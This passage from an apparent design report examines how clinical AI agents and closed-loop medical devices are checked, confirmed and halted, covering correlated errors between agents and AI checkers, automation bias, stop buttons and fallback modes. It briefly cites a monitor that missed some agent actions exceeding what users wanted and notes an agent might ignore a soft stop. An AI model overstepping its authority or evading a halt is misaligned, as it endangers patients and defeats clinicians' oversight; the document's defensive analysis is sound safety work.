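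| Arrangement | For the change from 20 to 40 units | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The EHR tells the doctor that the dose has changed | The patient injects 40 units |
| Click to continue | A box shows "40 units" and a button | The dose stays at 20 |
| Review afterwards | A pharmacist reads the week's changes on Friday | The patient injects 40 units every night |
| Independent confirmation | A pharmacist enters her own dose from her own data | The dose stays at 20 |

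The click and the independent confirmation both hold the order back. A click shows only that somebody pressed a button, while a matching dose shows that two ways of working it out gave the same number. Hospitals have had trouble with such distinctions for years. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) proposed a framework to define types of checking and separate them from other safety habits.

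An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure offers weaker protection than independent confirmation. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) contrast "human-in-the-loop" tools, where a person takes the final action, with "human-on-the-loop" agents, which work alone and pass difficult cases to a doctor. They point out that human-on-the-loop agents must recognise their own limits, which they think AI does much less well than passing medical exams. The insulin agent was confident in its 40 units, so it would not have asked. For an irreversible step, the type of action should trigger confirmation, however confident the agent is.

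### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an agent errs on 1 order in 200 and a checker misses 10 percent of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any error, 1 order in 2,000 is wrong and passes. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors have a cause that always misleads the checker too, such as a wrong weight in the record. The checker still catches 90 percent of the other half, but about 1 order in 364 is now wrong and passes, more than five times as many as before.

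In general, let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of its errors with a common cause that the checker always misses, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that the checker misses:

wrong orders that pass = *e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

With *e* = 0.005, *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, this gives 0.005 × 0.55 = 0.00275. All of these figures are illustrative. Changing them one at a time shows where improvement is worth most:

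| Change from the example | Wrong orders that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 364 |
| The checker misses 1 percent of other errors, not 10 | 1 in 396 |
| A second checker with the same blind spot joins the first | 1 in 396 |
| The agent errs half as often | 1 in 727 |
| Common causes account for 10 percent of errors, not 50 | 1 in 1,053 |

An otherwise perfect checker who is misled by the same record could not do better than 1 in 400 (*e* × *c*). Giving the existing checker a separate source for the patient's weight therefore reduces errors far more than hiring more such checkers or training them harder, which would achieve almost nothing.

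The formula leaves out the common-cause errors that checkers sometimes catch, for example when the recorded weight is absurd. In that case the figure falls between the two extremes. The formula also leaves out correct orders that a checker wrongly refuses, and these refusals harm patients in another way.

The formula shows how a test of a checker can mislead. If a tester plants wrong doses in the agent's output but leaves the record correct, she measures only *m*. She would report that the checker misses 10 percent of errors and predict 1 wrong order in 2,000. To find the true figure, she also has to plant wrong weights, insulin strengths and allergies in the record that the agent and checker both read, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

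### Evidence from hospital checks

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, so there is evidence on how well people perform them. Some of this research concerns orders for the wrong patient, which a clinician can easily place with the wrong chart open. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found these errors by searching for a sequence called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician cancels an order and then places it for another patient. The cancellation must come within ten minutes and the new order within ten more, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page on the group's research. Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after 223 such events and confirmed that 170 were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 in every 100,000. Voluntary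 reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to verify them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. A third group had no check. Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 28), and typing reduced them by 40 percent (29 to 50).

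The trial is good evidence that an approval step requiring some work is more effective than a click. It did not test independent confirmation, because the same clinician placed and checked the order. The better safeguard, typing the patient's initials, also would not work for an AI agent. A clinician who types the initials of the patient she has in mind may notice that they do not match the open chart, but an agent that has opened the wrong chart would copy the initials from it and pass every time. A useful identity check for an agent has to use information from outside the chart, such as the phone account from which the patient sent her readings.

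The retract-and-reorder measure is similarly limited because it counts only errors that the clinician who made them notices within minutes. An agent that never notices its mistakes would score zero. The standard searches also exclude orders that computers create, according to *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). A hospital that relied on the measure to monitor an agent would therefore see no wrong-patient orders from it, however many it placed. Clinicians commonly reconsider their orders. In one large health system, they cancelled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within half an hour during a single year, though not all were errors. Replacing those clinicians with an agent also removes this correction, unless the agent's maker builds in a substitute.

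The largest direct study of double-checking by two nurses is less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared it with the patient's record. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

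| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed, with one nurse sharing information that could influence the other | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses double-checked nearly every dose for which the policy required it, but the checks were rarely independent. For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether such checks work. It does show that a hospital can require confirmation and find high compliance in its audit, yet get little or no measurable protection.

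Where double checks were optional, nurses made them for 416 of 1,577 doses, and errors were less likely with them (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Because the checks were not assigned at random, it is unclear whether they prevented errors or whether nurses who chose to ask a colleague were already paying closer attention or working at quieter moments.

Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and only three were of good quality. One of those three, an observational study in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking with lower odds of error (odds ratio 0.44). Another recorded only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy.

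The third good study was a randomised simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. The researchers planted two errors, and nurses found them more often with a double check:

| Planted error | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

The sample was so small that the result for the wrong dose is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The double-check group also handled insulin while the other group handled a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin. In the simulation, independent checks found both errors more often than primed ones did.

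ISMP disputes the review's conclusion, pointing out that all seven studies that tested the question favoured double checks, and that hospitals often required the checks for every drug, which left too little time to do them properly. The evidence partly supports both sides. Poor studies that agree are weak support for a policy, but the lack of a measured benefit from rushed, primed checks is weak evidence about careful independent ones. For a device maker, the 33 percent detection rate may be the most useful number. If a checker catches only 33 percent of wrong doses and an agent errs on 1 order in 200, about 1 order in 300 will still be wrong after the check, even without counting common causes separately.

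### Clinicians who check AI advice

Clinicians who approve an agent's actions are at risk of automation bias, because the agent is usually right and writes fluently. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

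Training in the weaknesses of AI has not removed the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about six written cases. About 70 percent did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored an average of 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given error-free advice, according to Patel, who writes a health technology newsletter.

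Agents often support a request with a reason or a reference, and this can make the checker worse at her job. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, so the advice helped overall. The researchers also looked at cases where a physician and the model disagreed:

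| Physicians' response | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Took the advice when it was right and they were wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong | 92% | 35% |

The citation made physicians trust the model more, whether or not that trust was warranted, even though they had formed their own answers before seeing the model's. So hiding the agent's dose until the pharmacist has entered her own is not enough if she can then change hers to match. A disagreement should go to a third person, or at least require new information, such as from a call to the patient.

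Explanations have a similar problem. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from AI, summarises two earlier experiments. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

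In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Hudes reports that 225 physicians read intensive-care cases involving the brain and nervous system, with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 percent of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0 percent when it had not been steered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

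These experiments used written cases or images, with no patient at risk, and the researchers chose errors that looked plausible. They measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice, not how often AI gives it. Real checkers may take more care when patients are at risk. But the experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good agent would give, and people miss more of what they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. A tester who plants an error in every third order may therefore overestimate how well a pharmacist will catch errors that occur in 1 order in 200.

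### A second AI as checker

An AI checker is fast, cheap and available at any hour, but its independence depends mostly on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. But large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the checker from another supplier does not guarantee independence.

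*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A more capable agent will make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for another capable model to detect.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. There is even less reason to expect two models trained on much the same text to fail independently.

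Kim's 60 percent cannot be used as *c* in the formula. It comes from multiple-choice questions, which are an imperfect guide to clinical orders, and it does not measure how often the checker is right on questions the agent gets wrong. If the checker gets most of those right, agreement on a wrong answer matters less. The manufacturer has to run the actual agent and checker on the same cases and count how often both accept a wrong order.

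A second model can still be useful. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they received its opinion before or after forming their own. The first version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark built from real questions doctors had sent to specialists, reported that teams of different models made fewer potentially harmful recommendations than single models. Using different models lowers *c* somewhat, but not to zero.

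How much the checker sees also matters. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) states its finding in its title, and an agent's argument for its own request could plausibly steer a checking model in the same way. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to prevent this in its programming agent. A second model reads the user's instructions and the agent's requests but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot sway its decision. The second model still missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small and comes from programming, but this miss rate was measured on an AI checker in use, and it is higher than the illustrative 10 percent.

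A rule-based check is more independent than another model when the error comes from how models read and reason. A rule cannot find an argument persuasive, and it treats the same numbers in the same way every time. Its weakness is that it sees only what somebody thought to write down. It is also no more independent than a model if it reads the same faulty data. Four possible checkers for the insulin agent show the difference:

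| Checker | What it shares with the agent | Catches the wrong insulin strength? | Catches a patient who has stopped eating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Data and reasoning | Probably not | Only if it reads her message differently the second time |
| Another company's model, same record | Data and much of the training text | Perhaps, if 40 units looks odd to it | Perhaps, if it can read her messages |
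| A rule that compares the dose with the strength the pharmacy last dispensed | Little | Yes, if the pharmacy's data are right | No |
| A pharmacist who calls the patient | Little | Yes, if the patient knows her dose | Yes, if she asks |

Combining checkers helps when they miss different errors. Applying the pharmacy rule and then a model that reads the patient's messages would catch both errors in the table at little cost. Three models reading the same record would catch the wrong strength only if one of them flagged the dose as unusual. For this agent, a manufacturer with a limited budget should buy a connection to the pharmacy's data before a second model.

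### The cost of asking

Every confirmation takes somebody's time. In the children's hospital, a double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. At that rate, a clinic that made 200 insulin changes a week would spend more than 21 hours a week checking them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip or shorten these checks.

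The time spent on even very short checks adds up. NEJM Clinician describes a system in five New York emergency departments that made doctors wait at least 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. That may be worthwhile for an opioid but not for a routine blood test.

The more serious objection is that people who get frequent requests learn to approve them without looking. Hospital staff override many dose warnings for this reason, and users of AI agents seem to behave similarly. According to *Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 percent of the programming agent's requests for permission. A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a checker who faces 200 requests, one of them wrong, should approve 99.5 percent. The important measure is the share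 of wrong requests that people approve, which cannot be calculated from the overall approval rate.

Confirmation habits also change with experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let its programming agent work without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching and stepping in rather than confirming each step. That is sensible for software, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but not for an action that finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

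The usual remedy is to ask for confirmation less often. ISMP recommends independent double checks only for a few high-risk tasks, patients and drugs, and expects a small number of well-placed checks to work better than many. It also advises hospitals to consider stronger measures first, such as barriers and barcode scanning. For a device that takes actions, the choice of which steps to confirm beforehand can be based on the recovery window. Later review is enough if people can reliably correct an error within that window, and any other step needs confirmation first.

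Suppose 190 of the clinic's 200 weekly changes happen in the morning, when a reliable review at midday can still correct them, and ten happen shortly before bedtime. Confirming only those ten takes about an hour a week, which leaves time to call patients. The pharmacist would still see few errors, so she might approve out of habit. The clinic could occasionally plant a wrong order, which ordinary software would block before it reached the patient. This would keep errors from becoming so rare that she overlooks them, and it would show how many she catches.

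This approach is weak if the agent itself decides which actions are irreversible, because one mistake can produce both the wrong dose and the label that exempts it from review. The list of irreversible actions should therefore be stored in the gate.

### Stroke treatment

A thrombolytic for stroke has almost no recovery window, so on this reasoning a device should never start one without confirmation. But a patient with a blocked artery loses brain tissue while she waits. *Stroke Thrombolysis: Save a Minute, Save a Day* (Meretoja and colleagues, 2014) estimated that each minute saved before treatment gives patients an average of 1.8 extra days of healthy life. At that rate, each correctly chosen patient loses about nine days of healthy life to a five-minute confirmation.

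Whether this is worth paying depends on how often the device is wrong. Let *q* be the share of its proposals that are wrong, *k* the share of wrong proposals that the checker catches, *H* the healthy days that a wrong treatment costs on average, and *t* the delay in minutes. Confirmation does more good than harm if:

*q* × *k* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × 1.8 × *t*

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong treatment costs five years of healthy life, or 1,825 days.

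| Checker | Confirmation pays if the device is wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors in 5 minutes | 1 in 184 |
| Catches 90% of errors in 1 minute | 1 in 914 |
| Catches 33% of errors in 5 minutes | 1 in 68 |

The calculation leaves out patients whom the checker wrongly refuses to treat, and counting them would make confirmation less attractive. Always confirming an irreversible step is therefore not a safe rule in itself, because a slow check by someone who catches few errors could do more harm than letting the device act alone, if the device is accurate enough. No published evidence shows that a generative AI device is that accurate at starting thrombolytics.

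Checks also become less reliable under time pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could have caught before the drug was given, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. The simulations involved resuscitating children, not treating strokes, but the time pressure is similar.

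The reply still holds if the confirmation happens alongside other necessary work. The device can alert a stroke doctor as soon as the scan begins. She examines the images before seeing the device's reading, while a nurse prepares the drug. If she finishes before the drug is ready, the confirmation adds no delay and *t* is zero.

Here too, the confirmation has to use separate data. The dose of alteplase, a common thrombolytic, is 0.9 milligrams per kilogram. If the record of a 60-kilogram patient gives her weight as 90 kilograms, the device orders 81 milligrams instead of 54, and any doctor or program that repeats the calculation from the record will get the same wrong dose. A bed with a built-in scale can provide an independent weight within seconds.

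The system also needs a plan for when the doctor does not answer. The insulin agent can leave the dose unchanged. In a stroke, the system must not treat silence as approval, but it cannot wait indefinitely, because leaving the artery blocked is also irreversible. After a minute or two, it should call a second doctor and tell the team at the bedside that nobody has confirmed the treatment. The manufacturer has to measure the delay *t* on real night shifts, because the delay at 3 am matters most.

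Some urgent actions are better without confirmation. If a glucose sensor reads dangerously low and the patient does not respond, a device that can give glucagon should give it and notify somebody at once. She could die while the device waits for approval, whereas glucagon given on a false reading may make her feel sick and raise her glucose for a few hours.

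## Halting a sequence in progress

Independent confirmation can keep a bad step from starting. When an error comes to light partway through a series of linked steps, somebody has to halt the device. A halt prevents only further steps in the sequence. The FDA official Agler (2026) warns in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that an autonomous device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt or override it.

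### What a halt has to do

Suppose the insulin agent reviews its 140 patients overnight. At 2.10 am, the doctor on call learns that a batch of glucose sensors reads too high, and she presses a stop button. The agent has finished reviewing 60 patients, is partway through one and has 79 left.

A stop button must work whatever the model does. A button that closes the gate between the agent and the EHR meets this requirement, provided the closed gate refuses every new request, including automatic retries of requests that failed earlier. If the button only adds a sentence to the model's input, the model will not process it until it has finished its current response, and it may then continue anyway.

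Steps already under way are harder to deal with. Suppose the gate forwarded a dose change one second before the doctor pressed the button, and the EHR has not replied. The new dose may or may not be in the record. Sending the request again could create a second order, so the software has to check the medication list. Other orders are still in the clinic's half-hour hold, where ordinary software can withdraw them. The agent has also queued messages in the phone app for 7 am. Unless somebody clears that queue, patients will receive instructions based on faulty readings almost five hours after the halt.

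The halt also has to leave patients and records in a known state. The doctor needs a list showing which patients have a new dose, which still have the old one, and which have a changed record but have received no message about it. Undoing the completed steps is a separate job that nobody can start without this list.

### Halts by people, monitors and failures

| Cause of the halt | Example | What the agent's software can still do |
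|---|---|---|
| A person orders it | The doctor presses the stop button | Withdraw orders, clear queues and report |
| A monitor triggers it | A program stops the agent after 20 dose increases in an hour | The same, though nobody may be watching |
| Something fails | The connection to the EHR drops, or the agent loses its permission | Perhaps nothing |

A person who orders a halt usually knows why and can tell the staff what to check, but may learn of the problem hours late. A monitor can react within seconds at any hour, but only to what it measures.

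A simple monitor can stop an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the final draft of an amendment to the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, uses this example to mark the limits of the standard, which covers devices that automatically control something in a patient's body. Equipment that only stops or slows the infusion is a safety interlock and falls outside the standard, but equipment that also restarts the infusion when the oxygen level recovers is covered. The distinction is useful for agents too, because restarting a treatment is a separate clinical decision and may require a better monitor than stopping it does.

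A failure can leave the agent unable to withdraw an order or report what has happened, so protection has to come from outside the agent. For example, the agent could send a signal every minute to a separate program in the clinic, which would alert a nurse if two in a row were missing.

People sometimes cause this kind of halt on purpose, by withdrawing the permission of an agent they suspect of misbehaving. This prevents new orders, but it also stops the agent's software from cancelling old ones. But if the EHR does not check for withdrawn permissions at each request, the agent can keep writing until its token expires. The SMART specification recommends a five-minute lifetime for tokens used by software running without a user. A clinic can prepare for the clean-up by keeping a second login that lets ordinary software read and update orders but not create any.

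### Why stopping is not always safe

A woman with atrial fibrillation takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to prevent strokes, and her doctor decides to switch her to apixaban. Under the US label for apixaban, clinicians should stop warfarin, then start apixaban once her INR is below 2.0. The INR is a blood test result that rises as the blood takes longer to clot, and warfarin usually takes a few days to wear off. An AI agent handling the switch has to cancel the warfarin, tell her to stop taking it, order an INR test, read the result, order apixaban and tell her to start it.

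An agent is switching a patient from warfarin to apixaban. On Monday, it cancels the warfarin and tells her to stop taking it. On Tuesday, the clinic halts the agent because of an unrelated fault in its insulin messages. By Friday, the warfarin has worn off and nobody has ordered apixaban, so she is taking neither drug, even though she followed the clinic's instructions. A program that looks for wrong orders will not detect the gap, because the record contains none. The apixaban label carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, that stopping an oral blood thinner early raises the risk of clots.

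The added risk is small for one patient over a few days, but one command can stop the agent's work on many patients. Suppose 40 patients are at this point when the agent is halted, and nobody notices for three months. If their yearly risk of stroke without treatment is 5 percent, the expected number of strokes over that period is 0.5. Blood thinners prevent roughly two thirds of these strokes, so treatment would lower the figure to about 0.17. On these illustrative numbers, every three halts of this kind would cause about one extra stroke.

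The right response depends on how far the change has gone:

| When the halt arrives | What protects her | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent cancels the warfarin | Warfarin | She stays on warfarin |
| After the cancellation, before she misses a dose | Warfarin | Warfarin is back on her list, and she knows to take tonight's dose |
| She has stopped, and her INR is still 2 or above | Warfarin, wearing off | A named clinician has taken over the tests and the apixaban order |
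| Her INR is below 2, with no apixaban ordered | Little or nothing | She has apixaban today |
| She is taking apixaban | Apixaban | She stays on apixaban, and warfarin stays off her list |

No single rule works for every row. Restoring the warfarin is right on the first evening, but once she takes apixaban, it could lead her to take both drugs and bleed. Freezing everything is safe at the beginning and end of the change but dangerous in the middle. Letting the agent finish would work if the halt had nothing to do with this patient, but not if the clinic stopped the agent for choosing the wrong drugs.

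Reordering the steps can shorten the dangerous part. The doctor could sign the apixaban order before the agent cancels the warfarin, so that the patient already has the tablets at home when her INR falls. She might then start them too early, so the clinic would still have to tell her when to begin.

When some infusions stop, people have only minutes to respond. Noradrenaline (norepinephrine) narrows the blood vessels and maintains blood pressure in patients in shock. The body clears it so fast that blood pressure can collapse within minutes of a sudden stop, and under the drug's label, clinicians should reduce the dose gradually. The pump therefore has to keep running even if the device that adjusts the infusion halts.

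The designer then has to choose the infusion rate. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices that adjust vasopressors automatically. It describes reusing the last blood pressure reading as acceptable across a very short gap but hazardous over a longer one, because the device then responds to a pressure the patient no longer has. Freezing the infusion rate has a similar weakness, because the device may have just raised the dose in response to a falsely low reading. A rate that kept the pressure steady over the previous ten minutes may be a better choice, with an alarm that brings a nurse. The device can hold that rate only until the drug runs out, which takes half an hour for a syringe with 5 millilitres left at 10 millilitres an hour.

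Failures of this kind were common in at least one early system, which gave phenylephrine, another drug that raises blood pressure. Clinicians had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the pressure cuff. Taking over by hand can also slow the response to a change in pressure. According to Felippe and colleagues, the fastest devices respond within 10 to 30 seconds, while clinicians typically take more than two minutes to react when pressure falls.

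A manufacturer therefore has to define a safe state for each point in a sequence, including who must act and by when. For the woman changing blood thinners, the safe state that the EU's AI Act requires differs between Monday and Friday.

### Fallback modes in closed-loop devices

Physiological closed-loop devices are the best regulated precedent. They measure something in the patient's body and adjust a treatment to control it, as when a ventilator changes the oxygen it supplies in response to blood oxygen. The first edition of their standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), defines a fallback mode as the mode or state the system enters when its controller stops because of a detected fault.

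The word "detected" limits the protection to faults the device can recognize. A device can easily detect when a sensor stops sending data, but it may not detect that a sensor is reading 150 when the true value is 60. A doctor's decision to stop the device is not a fault, so the manufacturer has to define a safe state for that case as well.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which is not binding, recommends that manufacturers follow the standard on fallback modes and adds its own advice. The guidance covers disturbances in the patient as well as faults such as a disconnected sensor, a failed pump or lost communication between components. In its main example, a drug-delivery device loses its sensor and switches to open-loop delivery, where it keeps giving the drug at a predetermined level without feedback. The fallback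 must not interfere with a user who wants to take over.

The FDA recommends that the device tell the user that its mode has changed, why, and which mode it is now in. The user also needs the history of the patient's vital signs, the amount of drug the device has given and instructions for fixing the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should ask what doses the user gave by hand in the meantime, so that they count toward its limit on the total dose.

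This much detail is necessary because people who watch an automatic device can lose track of the patient and gradually lose their skills. The device can also hide a patient's decline, for example by giving more and more of a drug to keep blood pressure steady. The pressure alarm then stays silent, and when the device falls back, the nurse takes over a patient who is much sicker than the pressure suggests. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to show how much drug the device has given and to warn users when it nears its limits, such as when it has run at the maximum rate for longer than expected.

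The FDA expects manufacturers to test every fallback mode and alarm. If a mode depends on a user's response, the manufacturer should verify that users can respond and take the required action, allowing for reaction time. Tests should include noisy and missing sensor signals, a failed pump and realistic worst cases on the finished device. In clinical studies, manufacturers should record how users behave when the device enters a fallback mode, because some errors appear only in real use. The FDA leaves the exact specifications to the manufacturer.

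### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin systems connect a glucose sensor, a control program and a pump. The pump usually holds only rapid-acting insulin, so if delivery stops, a patient with type 1 diabetes can within hours develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Stopping delivery completely for a short time is a reasonable response to low glucose, but it is a poor response to most faults.

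If the Omnipod 5 system receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than its stored basal rate until a valid reading arrives and full automation resumes, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA data. A user can also turn the control program off, which puts the system into a manual mode (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2025), so halting the automation is separate from halting the insulin. Insulin systems that patients build from open-source software also return to a stored rate when the signal fails. The Austrian position paper *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* explains that this keeps insulin flowing and reduces the risk of ketoacidosis. It advises frequent glucose checks, since nothing then adjusts the dose automatically.

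One device may need different fallbacks for different faults. The trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* describes a system whose control program runs on a phone. If the sensor readings or the phone become unavailable, the pump returns to its stored rates within 30 minutes. If the control program loses contact with the pump while the sensor still works, the pump can suspend insulin when glucose is low. Suspension depends on a glucose reading, so it cannot protect a patient whose sensor has failed.

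*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* points out that a badly set stored rate can expose patients to persistently low or high glucose after a fallback. Suppose a woman's stored rate is 1 unit an hour, but after a day of hiking she needs only half that. If her system returns to the stored rate at midnight, she receives 3 extra units by 6 am. If each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, that is enough to lower it by about 150 mg/dL.

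US rules for these control programs are binding. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) put them into 21 CFR 862.1356, after the agency authorised the first such device, Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019. A manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when communication between the connected devices is interrupted, lost or restored, and that the system correctly handles and records critical events during the gap, such as a command or a blocked tube. Reconnection needs its own test because the control program may have no record of insulin that the patient took in the meantime.

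The control program must keep a record of at least:

- its commands and the confirmations it received
- malfunctions in itself and the connected devices
- alarms, and whether anybody acknowledged them
- gains and losses of connection

This record lets an investigator distinguish a command the program never sent from one the pump never carried out. The rule requires the measures to be appropriate "as determined by FDA" but gives no number of minutes for any of them. It is therefore less exact than the FDA's rule for glucose sensors, which sets minimum numerical standards for accuracy.

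The FDA's *Product Classification* also has a category for control programs that only suspend and resume insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), a Medtronic program that predicts low glucose has no user interface, and the pump or a phone app handles its alerts. A test of whether the patient learns about a suspension therefore has to include the pump and the app.

Control-IQ's pivotal trial, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. In the automated group, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent. It stayed at 59 percent in the comparison group, which used a sensor and pump without the automation. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, and one person in the automated group had ketoacidosis. The typical user's system was in automatic mode 90 percent of the time, leaving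 about two and a half hours a day outside it. The good average results include those hours, but the trial had too few serious events to show much about how dangerous a single overnight failure might be.

Recalls and safety notices show how halts go wrong. In 2024, a version of Tandem's iPhone app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the insulin pump's battery and could shut the pump down early. By mid-April, the company had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. A fault outside the pump had stopped insulin delivery altogether, since a pump without power cannot deliver even a fallback rate.

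In August 2025, Tandem warned that a speaker fault in some t:slim X2 pumps could trigger a malfunction alarm that stops insulin delivery. The company reported 59 injuries and no deaths. The pump halted as designed when it detected the fault, but the halt itself put patients at risk. Continuing at the basal rate with a vibrating alarm might have been safer, although a pump that cannot sound an alarm may fail to wake a patient whose tube is blocked.

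A false reading can also halt a treatment without any detected fault. In November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, and it reported 736 serious events and seven deaths worldwide as possibly related. Such a reading can lead an automated system to suspend insulin that the patient needs. The figures cover all users of the sensors, with or without a pump that acted on the readings, so they do not show how often automated systems wrongly suspended insulin. Injury reports cannot give a failure rate, because many injuries go unreported and some reported injuries have other causes.

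### What carries over to AI agents

| | Automated insulin pump | AI agent in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | More insulin, less or none | Orders, prescriptions, messages and bookings |
| Feedback | A glucose reading every few minutes | A test result next week, a patient's reply, or nothing |
| Typical fault | Missing data or a blocked tube | A wrong plan that looks like a right one |
| What has to stop | One pump | The EHR, the pharmacy, the laboratory and the patient |
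| Fallback | Low-glucose suspension or a stored rate | Different at each step |

The method also works well for AI agents. A clinician can choose the fallback in advance, as she does a basal rate, and the manufacturer can test whether users understand it. For the insulin agent, the obvious fallback is the last dose the doctor approved. Like a stored basal rate, that dose may no longer be right, because the patient may have lost weight or stopped eating since it was set. The rules on reconnection also apply, so an agent that comes back after a day offline has to check what the staff did in the meantime before it changes anything.

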